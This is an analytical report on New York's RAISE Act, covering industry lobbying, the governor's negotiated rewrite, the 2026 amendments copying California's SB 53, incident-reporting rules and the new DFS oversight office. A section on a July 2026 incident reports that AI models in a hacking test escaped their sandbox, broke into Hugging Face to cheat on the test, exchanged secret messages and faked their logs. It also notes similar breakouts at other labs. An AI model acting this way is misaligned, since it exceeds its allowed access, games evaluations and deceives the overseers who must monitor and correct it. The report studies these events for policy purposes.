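The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google advertisements on the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times from late June to early October. Some of its Facebook advertisements gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. American Innovators Network's web page *Protect New York's Tech Economy* asked for help against the bill and claimed that "hundreds of thousands" of jobs were at risk.

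The AI Alliance began running its own advertisements on November 23, warning that the bill would slow a technology sector "powering 400,000 high-tech jobs". That figure covers the whole sector, and the bill would have applied to perhaps ten companies, so neither campaign had shown that so many jobs depended on the bill. Field (2025) estimated in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

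Field also pointed out that the alliance's members included universities, among them Cornell and New York University, two founders of Empire AI. The bill exempted universities' academic research, but the AI Alliance argued that companies might end joint projects with New York universities to avoid the bill's duties. Field asked several member universities whether they knew about the advertisements. Only Northeastern replied, but it had not provided a comment by the time the article appeared. Membership alone does not show that the universities opposed the bill.

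When Hochul signed the bill, its sponsors said their opponents had spent "millions". Reporters traced a few hundred thousand dollars to particular groups lobbying on the bill. The true total was higher, because that figure leaves out Alphabet, Meta and the older trade associations, but the published records do not establish that it reached millions.

The known sums were small by Albany's standards. Lobbyists reported $384.8 million in spending on lobbying state and local government in 2025, according to City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026). The tenth-largest client, a real estate developer, spent $1.8 million, and no AI developer was among the top ten. Gounardes nevertheless told Transformer that he had not seen lobbying so intense since social media companies fought his bill on children's online safety two years earlier.

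### The campaign for a signature

Supporters had less money and relied on letters and well-known backers. In June, Accountable Tech (2025), a group that campaigns for regulation of technology companies, urged Hochul to sign the bill. By October, the bill's supporters included labor groups, startups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Transformer, which did not name the labor groups or the companies.

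The Tech Oversight Project joined a coalition letter on November 17 that compared AI with social media, which the coalition said had harmed young people while going unregulated for more than a decade. On December 12, more than 150 parents asked Hochul in The Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025) to sign the bill as passed. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media.

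The parents overstated what the bill would do for children. They wrote that a company would have to hold back a model that encouraged minors to harm themselves. The bill required this only if the model posed a risk of critical harm, and few cases of self-harm would have met that test. They also praised the bill for not creating "a new bureaucracy", but a week later the sponsors won a new state office, one of their main gains.

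### A text from California

After Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, the industry could ask Hochul to adopt a law that already existed. Until then, her simplest choices had been to sign a bill that most of the industry disliked or to veto one that had passed the Senate almost unanimously.

California's text had practical advantages for the governor. The largest developers would have to follow it from January 2026 whatever New York did, so an identical New York law would require little more of them. The text had also come through a negotiation with the companies, and a Democratic governor had signed it in the state where most of them are based.

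In early October, people close to the bill told Transformer that SB 53 had made an outright veto unlikely, but they feared that Hochul would weaken the RAISE Act under industry pressure. The sponsors wanted other states to treat SB 53 as a minimum. In Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), Tech:NYC's Julie Samuels urged New York to use it as a common standard instead.

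### Hochul's opening proposal

In the week of December 8, Hochul called for the bill and sent lawmakers a redline, a copy marked with the changes she wanted. She had crossed out the entire text. Two people who had reviewed the replacement said it was almost word for word SB 53, according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

The proposal's contents are well established, although the first reports relied on unnamed people. A Bloomberg Government reporter viewed the document on December 11 for *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). City & State received a draft, and Route Fifty republished its article.

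In early coverage, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cited an unnamed person as saying that the proposal no longer required companies to report security incidents. This was wrong or oversimplified, since Lapowsky and Dayen both described a weaker reporting duty in the new text. The person may have meant that the list of reportable events was shorter.

Lapowsky's sources said the proposal went further than Tech:NYC had requested in its talks with lawmakers, because the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Tech:NYC declined to comment, and Samuels was publicly recommending California's law, so the claim is unconfirmed.

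A copy of SB 53 would have let New York's attorney general sue a company that broke its rules, and it would have stayed in force if California later repealed its own law. It would have required nothing new of companies that were already complying. One of those sources also saw little difference between signing such a text and vetoing the bill, since the companies already had to obey the same rules in California, but that understates what a New York law would have added.

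### From stalemate to signature

Reports of a deadlock rely almost entirely on unnamed sources. One told Lapowsky that the governor's message was "Take it or leave it." Three told City & State that neither side would move and that a veto looked likely if the rewrite was Hochul's final offer. Finger Lakes Public Radio also relied on three people familiar with the talks. These reporters may have spoken to some of the same people, so their accounts are not necessarily independent. Most of the quoted complaints came from people who wanted a stronger bill, and Hochul's staff would not discuss the negotiations.

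On-the-record comments were less bleak. In the Finger Lakes Public Radio report, published in the final week, Bores said he was still talking with the governor's office. Gounardes wrote more bluntly on X that New York could either lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure" of technology companies and venture capitalists, according to Fox News.

One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that Leading the Future, the super PAC then advertising against Bores, had "scared" Hochul. Bores also thought the ads were partly a message to her. Neither offered evidence of what Hochul thought, and her spokesperson said she judged bills on their merits.

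Both sides had reasons to settle. A veto would have left the sponsors with no law and little hope of an override. If Hochul had vetoed the bill, she would have blocked state regulation of AI days after President Trump signed an executive order against it on December 11 and she defended the states' right to regulate. She also needed lawmakers to pass her replacement text. A compromise is therefore unsurprising, but no participant has published a detailed account of who conceded which points.

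In a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, Bores confirmed only that he, Gounardes and Hochul had negotiated successfully that week. Hochul signed the bill on Friday, December 19.

### What the sponsors won back and what they lost

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) gives the fullest account of the agreement. The table combines that account with the sponsors' release and the earlier reports on the redline.

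| Subject | Bill passed in June | Hochul's opening proposal | December agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if people might die | 72 hours |
| Reasonable belief that an incident has happened | Must report | No duty until the incident is certain | Must report |
| Safety plan | Detailed tests and reasonable protections | How the company "approaches" risks | How the company "handles" risks, in detail |
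| New state office | No | Not in California's text | Yes, in DFS |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Test of a company's size | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Clause on distilled models | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on dangerous deployments | Yes | No | No |

The reporting deadline was a clear gain. If a company reasonably believed on a Monday that its model had caused a serious incident, it would have to tell New York by Thursday. Under the California wording, as City & State described it, the company could wait until it was certain and then take 15 more days, unless lives were in imminent danger.

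The change from "approach" to "handle" was smaller. A company can describe its approach in general terms, but an account of how it handles a risk should include what its staff do. The words "in detail" strengthen that reading. The company still chooses the measures, though, and the agreement does not require them to be adequate.

The new office was probably the sponsors' most important gain, because lawmakers gave it power to write rules and charge developers fees to fund its work. Under the bill passed in June, reports would simply have gone to two existing parts of the state government.

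The losses were larger. The ban was the only provision that could have stopped a company from releasing a model it had honestly described as dangerous. Under the revenue test, the heaviest duties did not apply to companies that spend a lot on computing before they have much to sell. Transformer had cited Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, as an example. Lapowsky's sources complained that dropping the clause on distillation let Chinese developers such as DeepSeek "off the hook", although the clause would not have covered a company that had made only one cheap copy.

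### Hochul's reason

In her approval memorandum, Hochul made one criticism of the bill, that it lacked "adequate specificity". The criticism had some merit, and both NetChoice and the AI Alliance had made it before. Berman and Oberfield quoted her as promising published frameworks with "standardized criteria" instead. California's text provides such criteria by listing the subjects a framework must cover, so a company can check whether it has left one out.

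Specificity does not explain the rest of the rewrite. The $10 million and $30 million limits were as exact as the $1 million limit Hochul proposed, and the distillation clause had a precise threshold of $5 million. She could also have made the ban more specific instead of removing it, for instance by letting a regulator define unreasonable risk. The memorandum gives no reason for removing it. Berman and Oberfield concluded that companies and other interested parties had "aggressively asserted their views" and persuaded her to moderate the bill.

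### Verdicts on the deal

Hochul and the sponsors praised the agreement for nearly opposite reasons. She said it created "a unified benchmark" with California. Gounardes told City & State that he and his colleagues had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

Gounardes's claim was defensible in December 2025, when California had the only comparable law, and New York's agreement had a faster deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a dedicated office. California was still ahead on whistleblower protection, which SB 53 expressly provides and the New York sponsors had dropped from their bill in June. Bores's more modest claim was easier to support. New York did go beyond SB 53, but mainly in how the state learns of incidents and supervises companies, not in what companies may release.

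On December 15, the director of The Tech Oversight Project praised parents and young people for urging Hochul to sign the bill as passed (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). On December 20, the group called the signing a "key victory" but did not mention the ban that had been dropped from the bill (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025).

Critics were harsher. Dayen accused Hochul of "gutting" the bill, but he was writing about her opening proposal, before the sponsors won back some provisions. Field called the signed version "defanged". She was right that it dropped the ban and lowered the fines, but she also wrote that Hochul had lengthened the deadline for reporting incidents, which the final agreement did not do. Berman and Oberfield, lawyers who had not campaigned on either side, found that the law did not go substantively further than California's.

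OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law after Hochul signed it, while continuing to ask for federal legislation (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the laws in both states but told the IAPP that they should be "the starting point, not the finish line".

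## What did the amendments change?

The second law, S8828/A9449, repealed the entire article that Hochul had signed in December 2025 and replaced it with text taken mostly from California's SB 53. The table below compares the three statutes, using the New York State Senate's prints of the passed bill and the amending bill, and the copy of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

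| | Passed bill | SB 53 | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Harm threshold | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Same as SB 53 |
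| Safety plan | Reasonable protections and a detailed testing procedure | How a large developer "approaches" ten subjects | How a large developer "handles" the same ten subjects, "in detail" |
| Release | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed with a published report | Allowed with a published report and, for large developers, registration |
| Reportable events | Critical harm; also theft of weights, unrequested behavior, failed controls or unauthorized use, if the event shows an increased risk of critical harm | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control, that injures or kills someone; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its own model | Same as SB 53 |
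| Reporting time | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million, plus court orders | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Employee protection | None | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous reporting channel at large developers | None |
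| Effective date | March 19, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The sponsors cut an annual audit and a section protecting employees from the bill before the June 2025 vote, although Cooley lists both among the provisions that the 2026 amendments removed.

### No ban and no duty to prevent unreasonable risk

The amended Act drops the passed bill's ban on dangerous deployments. It also drops the separate duty to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

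The final text instead requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. If the results show that the model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent, the company may still release it that day, as long as its own framework allows it. City & State wrote that developers would have to provide a warning in their safety plans, which is not quite what the text requires.

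In the findings at the start of the amended Act, the Legislature says that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the risks, but no later section requires due care. A court might use the findings to interpret an unclear clause, but the attorney general could not sue a company for ignoring them. People could still sue for negligence, but only after they had been harmed.

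The amendments also narrowed the meaning of "deploy". Under the passed bill, a company's use of a model in its own business counted as deployment. Under the amended Act, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to someone else, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A company can therefore run a new model internally for a year without having to publish a transparency report on it.

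### A new measure of disaster

The amended Act's central term is catastrophic risk, which starts at 51 deaths or serious injuries. The passed bill's term, critical harm, started at 100. A single attack that killed 60 people would meet the new threshold but not the old one. But the new definition requires the harm to arise from a single incident. If three groups each killed 40 people in separate attacks with the help of the same model, the passed bill could have counted the 120 deaths together, while under the amended Act each attack would fall below the threshold.

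The incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The amended law lists far fewer crimes than the passed bill, which covered any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The clause on evading control partly offsets this, because it applies whether or not the model commits a crime. Mondaq adds the condition that the evasion must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", but those words come from the definition of a reportable incident and would be circular in the definition of catastrophic risk.

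The amended Act does not count the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model. For example, a developer whose model explains how to culture a dangerous bacterium may point to a textbook that does the same, but not to a rival's chatbot. The passed bill had left open whether a company could rely on what its rivals had already released.

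Under the Act, a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. If an autonomous cyberattack cost a bank $300 million in repairs and $5 billion in market value, only the $300 million would count, well short of the threshold.

The amendments also replaced the three conditions for harm inflicted by another person with a simpler test of whether there is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's work will "materially contribute" to the harm. Courts will still have to decide how much help is material, but the answer now affects what a company must assess and disclose rather than whether it may release the model.

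### From computing cost to revenue

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the move from a test of computing cost to one of revenue as a narrowing of the law. The change does narrow the law for laboratories that spend heavily but sell little, but the amendments can widen it for established companies, because a model no longer has to cost any particular amount. If a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million, the amended Act treats the company as a large frontier developer, although the passed bill would not have covered the model. Falling computing costs would have taken models out of the passed bill's coverage, but they will not take models out of the amended Act's.

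City & State reported that the old cost test would also have covered AI companies in countries such as China, where they generally have lower revenue. This is true of a Chinese startup, but a Chinese technology group with large sales in other businesses would meet the revenue test through its affiliates if its model operated in New York.

The amended Act leaves unclear whether a company that modifies another developer's model could itself count as a frontier developer. The Act's computing total includes the original training run and any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them. For example, a small firm might download a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spend a few thousand dollars adapting it. If the original developer's computing counted toward the firm's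 total, the firm would be a frontier developer. The better reading is that it doesn't count, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing that "the person has used, or intends to use". The state could settle the question by issuing a rule.

### Duties of all frontier developers and of large ones

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has three duties under the amended Act.

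First, the developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. None of these items concerns the model's dangers. Developers already publish much of this in documents called system cards or model cards, and a card that contains the required items is enough.

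Second, the developer must report critical safety incidents. Third, it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.

The passed bill's rule on false statements covered only statements and omissions connected with the required documents, and only if the developer made them knowingly. The amended rule covers claims about catastrophic risk made anywhere, including in interviews and advertisements. The developer has a defense only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a chief executive who sincerely but carelessly said on a podcast that a model could not help with pathogens might have broken the law.

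Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, summarize their risk assessments in their transparency reports, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must register, pay fees, and summarize for the state the risks from their own use of their models.

Under the amended Act, a developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The passed bill let developers redact for similar reasons without explaining the redactions, but it gave two state agencies the right to see nearly all of the full protocol on request. The amended Act does not include that right, which is a loss for the state because a regulator that sees only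 the public version cannot easily tell whether a redaction is justified.

### A $150 million model and $50 million in revenue

A hypothetical firm has spent $150 million on computing to train one model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It had revenue of $50 million last year and has no affiliates.

Under the passed bill, the firm would have been a large developer, subject to every duty in the law, including the ban on dangerous deployments. A first violation could have cost it $10 million, a fifth of its annual revenue.

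Under the amended Act, the same firm is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and publish the basic report, which could fit on one web page. It does not have to write a framework or publish safety test results. If it breaks one of its duties, the attorney general can't seek a penalty under the Act.

The result changes if a company with $2 billion in revenue controls the firm, because the Act adds affiliates' revenue to the firm's own. An investor that owns a fifth of the firm's shares without controlling it would probably not be an affiliate.

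If the firm's revenue rose from $50 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 1, 2028, and would have only the lighter duties throughout 2027. AI companies can grow that quickly, so the delay could matter.

### The duty to follow one's own framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe in detail how the company handles ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, the protections it applies above those thresholds, its review of those protections before release or extensive internal use, and its use of outside evaluators. They also include the security of unreleased weights, incident response, and the internal management that makes sure staff follow the framework.

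No clause requires the thresholds to be low or the protections to be effective, so a company's obligations depend largely on how it words its framework. Because companies must comply with what they write, they have a reason to promise less. One company might promise not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen until two outside teams have failed to break its safeguards. It would violate the Act if it released such a model after only one team's test. Another company that promised to "consider outside testing where appropriate" could release the same model with no outside test, and it would be hard to show that it had violated the Act.

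The words "in detail" limit this somewhat. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company publishes a document that does not meet the Act's requirements, and could argue that a vague framework is not detailed. Their effect will depend on whether New York is willing to sue over a weak framework and on how a court interprets "in detail".

Outsiders may struggle to prove that a company broke a promise in its framework, because the company writes the framework and is also the first to interpret it. In an early dispute under SB 53, in February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it had complied. Fortune (2026) reported that the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

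A company can also change its framework, and the Act does not state which version binds it during the 30 days it has to publish the change. A developer might drop a safeguard on June 1, release a model without it on June 2, and publish the new framework on July 1. The attorney general could argue that on June 2 the company had failed to comply with the only framework it had published. That argument seems stronger, since the Act requires a company to comply with a framework it has made public, but the text leaves room for dispute.

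### Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use

Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. A model that writes code or runs experiments inside a laboratory can do harm there, for instance by disabling the software that monitors it. The bill as passed would have applied the safety protocol and the ban to this internal use.

The amended Act relies on disclosure to the state. A large frontier developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The company must also send the Department of Financial Services (DFS) a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review reports that, under current DFS guidance, each summary is due within 30 days after the calendar quarter ends.

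This duty differs from California's in who controls the schedule, although Cooley describes the two as the same. In California, the developer may specify another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing. In New York, the state office must agree to the other schedule, so a developer cannot decide by itself to report once a year.

The duty has a weakness in both states. It covers "any assessment", but neither law sets how often a company must make one or how thorough it must be. A developer that assessed its internal risks once a year could have little to report in the other three quarters. But if its framework promised monthly assessments, skipping them would be a violation.

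The summaries are supposed to be confidential, but the clause that exempts them from New York's Freedom of Information Law contains an apparent mistake. It refers to assessments under section 1421, but the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. The drafters seem to have copied California's wording after moving the duty to a different section. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which gives the codified text, has the same error. A court would probably read the clause as the Legislature meant it, and the general exemption for trade secrets would protect much of the material anyway.

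### Reports within 72 and 24 hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to DFS within 72 hours. The period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

The report must include the details that the passed bill required, and now also state whether the event involved internal use. The company may correct or add to the report later.

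If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to Mondaq's account, the developer must still send DFS the 72-hour report. The early notice may allow the police to prevent an injury, while the report helps DFS study what went wrong.

The 24-hour rule has a gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and most kinds require that someone has already suffered harm. Suppose a model has escaped its developer's control and is about to cut the power to a hospital. If nobody is hurt yet and the model hasn't deceived the developer, then on a literal reading no critical safety incident has occurred, and the developer has no duty under the Act to warn anyone. Most companies would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it, but an emergency rule should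 not apply only after someone is hurt.

### Stolen weights that have injured no one

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that can give real help with a biological weapon. The developer discovers the theft on a Monday. Nobody has used the model to hurt anyone.

Under the passed bill, the theft of a model's weights was a safety incident if it provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. A criminal's possession of a dangerous model would very likely have met that test. The developer would then have had to report the theft to the attorney general and the homeland security division within 72 hours of learning of it.

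Under the amended Act, the developer does not have to report the theft. Theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". No catastrophe has happened, and the clause on models that deceive their developers doesn't apply because the thief was a person.

If the thief used the model two months later to make a toxin that injured even one person, the theft would become reportable, and the 72 hours would begin once the developer had good reason to believe this had happened. By then, the state would have lost two months in which it could have warned hospitals or helped search for the thief.

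The developer might still face a penalty for the theft itself. Its framework has to describe how it protects unreleased weights, and a company that did not follow its own security practices would violate the Act. But if the company followed them and the weights were stolen anyway, the Act would not require it to tell the state.

New York copied this limit from the reporting rule in California's SB 53. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 uses a broader definition, which includes theft of model weights that causes property damage without injury, but New York did not adopt it.

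### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested the definition. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the outside. They reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test.

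California's rule was in force at the time. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a state emergency-services official, told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. New York's reporting duty had not started, but its definition of a critical safety incident is the same as California's.

Most of the definition clearly does not apply. OpenAI lost control of its models, but the reports describe no deaths or injuries. The models carried out a cyberattack without human direction, which is one of the listed kinds of catastrophic conduct, but the reports describe nothing close to $1 billion in damage.

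The clause on deception is harder to apply. It makes an incident reportable if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause does not apply inside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reported that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer.

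The exclusion in California's law probably does not cover the OpenAI incident, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law excludes tests meant to provoke a model into deceiving its developer, while OpenAI was testing hacking. The models had instructions to hack but none to leave the test environment or falsify logs. A company could argue that a hacking test naturally invites a model to get around controls, but the law's words "this behavior" seem to refer to deception.

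The remaining question is whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The models escaped a sealed environment and broke into another company, which are reasons to think it did. But they were apparently after test answers, and a regulator could conclude that cheating on a test doesn't show that level of risk.

In his reported comment, Snow does not explain which condition the attack failed to meet, and he spoke before METR and another research group published their findings in late August. His view is the best available guide to how New York would treat a similar event, but the state's regulator does not have to follow it. The bill as passed would have been easier to apply. The models acted in ways no user had requested and the technical controls failed, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack unless it could argue that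 the risk of critical harm had not increased.

It is also unclear when the 72 hours would have begun, because people outside OpenAI lack the evidence to say when it knew enough to trigger the deadline. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but the outside investigators studied only June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

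The state might instead have learned of the incident through a quarterly summary, if OpenAI had assessed the risk afterward and if an evaluation counts as internal use, which the amended Act doesn't define. The summary for the quarter ending in September would have been due at the end of October, more than three months after the attack.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta also did not trigger SB 53, and that OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. If California does, New York's definition will not change unless New York's lawmakers amend it.

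### Lower penalties, and only for large developers

The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The attorney general can seek a penalty for four kinds of violation: failing to publish or submit a required document that meets the Act's standards, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework.

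The penalty clause applies only where "a large frontier developer" does one of these things. The codified clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), also names only large frontier developers, and California's penalty clause has the same limit. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) discusses the penalties in its section on provisions that apply to every frontier developer, which could lead a smaller company to think, wrongly, that it faces a $1 million fine.

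Smaller developers therefore have duties but face no penalty for breaching them. If a laboratory with $400 million in revenue hid an incident that injured dozens of people, the attorney general could not fine it under the Act.

New York's Executive Law might fill part of the gap. It lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly or persistently breaks the law, and the amended Act preserves remedies under existing law. This could work against a developer that repeatedly ignored its duties, but it would be less useful against one that failed only once to report an incident.

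The same law could also matter for large developers, because the amendments removed the attorney general's express power under the Act to seek an injunction. If a large developer released a model in breach of its own framework, the state could seek money under the Act but not a court order to withdraw the model.

The fines are small for large companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line, and a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. Like the passed bill, the Act does not explain how to count violations, so separate failures could add up to a larger fine. Large companies may worry more about publicity and the cost of a lawsuit than about the fine.

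### Does the amended Act go further than SB 53?

The sponsors claimed that New York's law offers key protections beyond California's, and the text supports them on incident reporting, fines for repeat violations and rulemaking. New York's state office has broad power to write rules, which California's emergency-services office lacks.

The sponsors' release on the New York State Senate's website also claimed that the law "expands access" to incident reports. It does so for governments but not for the public, since both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. New York's office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental bodies in general. SB 53 lists the bodies that may receive incident reports and has no similar clause for the summaries.

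Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* called the differences between the two laws "modest", which is fair for the duties the laws place on companies.

The 72-hour reporting deadline, the sponsors' best-known gain, is also less useful than it appears. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and the most alarming AI incident of 2026 apparently did not meet that definition. Because almost no event has to be reported, a faster deadline gives the state little extra information. New York would have gained more from a broader definition, even with California's 15-day deadline.

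California's SB 53 clearly protects employees more than New York's law does. It covers staff whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The danger does not have to involve a violation of law. A large developer must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, send the person who made the report a monthly update, and share the disclosures with its directors and officers at least every quarter.

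An employee who sues only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

These protections matter most where the reporting rules are weakest. A developer does not have to report stolen weights that have injured no one, or a model that escaped without doing catastrophic damage, so the state may learn of such events only if an employee reports them. SB 53 would protect a safety researcher in San Francisco who did so, but one in Manhattan would probably have to rely on New York's general Labor Law, which doesn't require an anonymous channel or regular reports to the company's directors.

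## What can the new oversight office do?

The amended Act creates an office to register large frontier developers, receive their reports and write rules. It is part of the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks, insurers and cryptocurrency businesses. The state calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The office can demand certain information and fine a company that fails to register, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a release.

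### Why a financial regulator runs the office

The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) has experience in cybersecurity that helps qualify it to house the new office, though it may seem an odd home for work on biological weapons and AI models that escape control. That experience is a better qualification than the department's rules on how financial companies use AI, which its acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, cited when Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, according to a release carried by EIN Presswire. Since 2017, a DFS regulation known as Part 500 has required banks, insurers and other licensed businesses to keep a written security program and report serious incidents within 72 hours. DFS has investigated hundreds of cybersecurity incidents, and it amended the regulation in 2023 after finding how much companies could do to protect themselves.

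Bores drew the same comparison in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* while the bill was awaiting Hochul's signature. He argued that New York had "already solved this problem in cybersecurity" by setting minimum standards, so that no company felt pressure to cut corners. Companies that follow Part 500 still suffer breaches, so "solved" is too strong. But DFS has staff who know how to read a security plan and handle an urgent report from a company in trouble.

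The department also had the administrative systems in place. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that since 2022 DFS had overhauled its technology, opened its first data governance office and hired its first chief technology officer. DFS already charges the industries it supervises for the cost of supervision, and the amended Act extends that arrangement to AI.

The Act is a significant expansion of DFS's authority to AI developers outside finance, as Alston & Bird wrote, but the department has far less power over those developers than over a bank. DFS can send examiners into a bank to read its records, and it can take away a bank's license. Part 500 applies only to businesses that need a license or similar permission under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws.

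### Registration, fees and daily fines

Under the New York State Legislature's text, a large frontier developer's disclosure statement must give:

- the company's name and every name it does business under
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices
- its main owners
- three people whom the state can contact

DIGIT decides the form of the statement and can ask for more information. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially.

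The rule on owners is stricter for private companies. They must name everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only an owner of 50% or more. An investor with an 8% stake in a private developer would appear in the filing, but could be left out after the developer went public. The public would lose little information, because federal securities rules require anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it.

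DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed disclosure statements, without their contact details. The Act does not specify whether the list must include the companies' owners. It exempts incident reports from public records requests but not disclosure statements, so a journalist could request the statements. To keep its investors secret, a company would have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for trade secrets.

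Large frontier developers pay the office's costs in "pro rata shares", which the Act doesn't define. The state budget provides $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. That figure needs confirmation from a state document, but it illustrates how much the formula matters. If the Act covered only two companies, one with $60 billion in revenue and one with $600 million, and DFS divided $10.4 million equally, each would pay $5.2 million, more than five times the maximum penalty for a first violation. If DFS divided the same amount by revenue, the smaller company would pay about $103,000.

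Bloomberg Government expected the law to apply to a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The formula matters more with so few companies, because each one that enters or leaves the group changes what the others owe.

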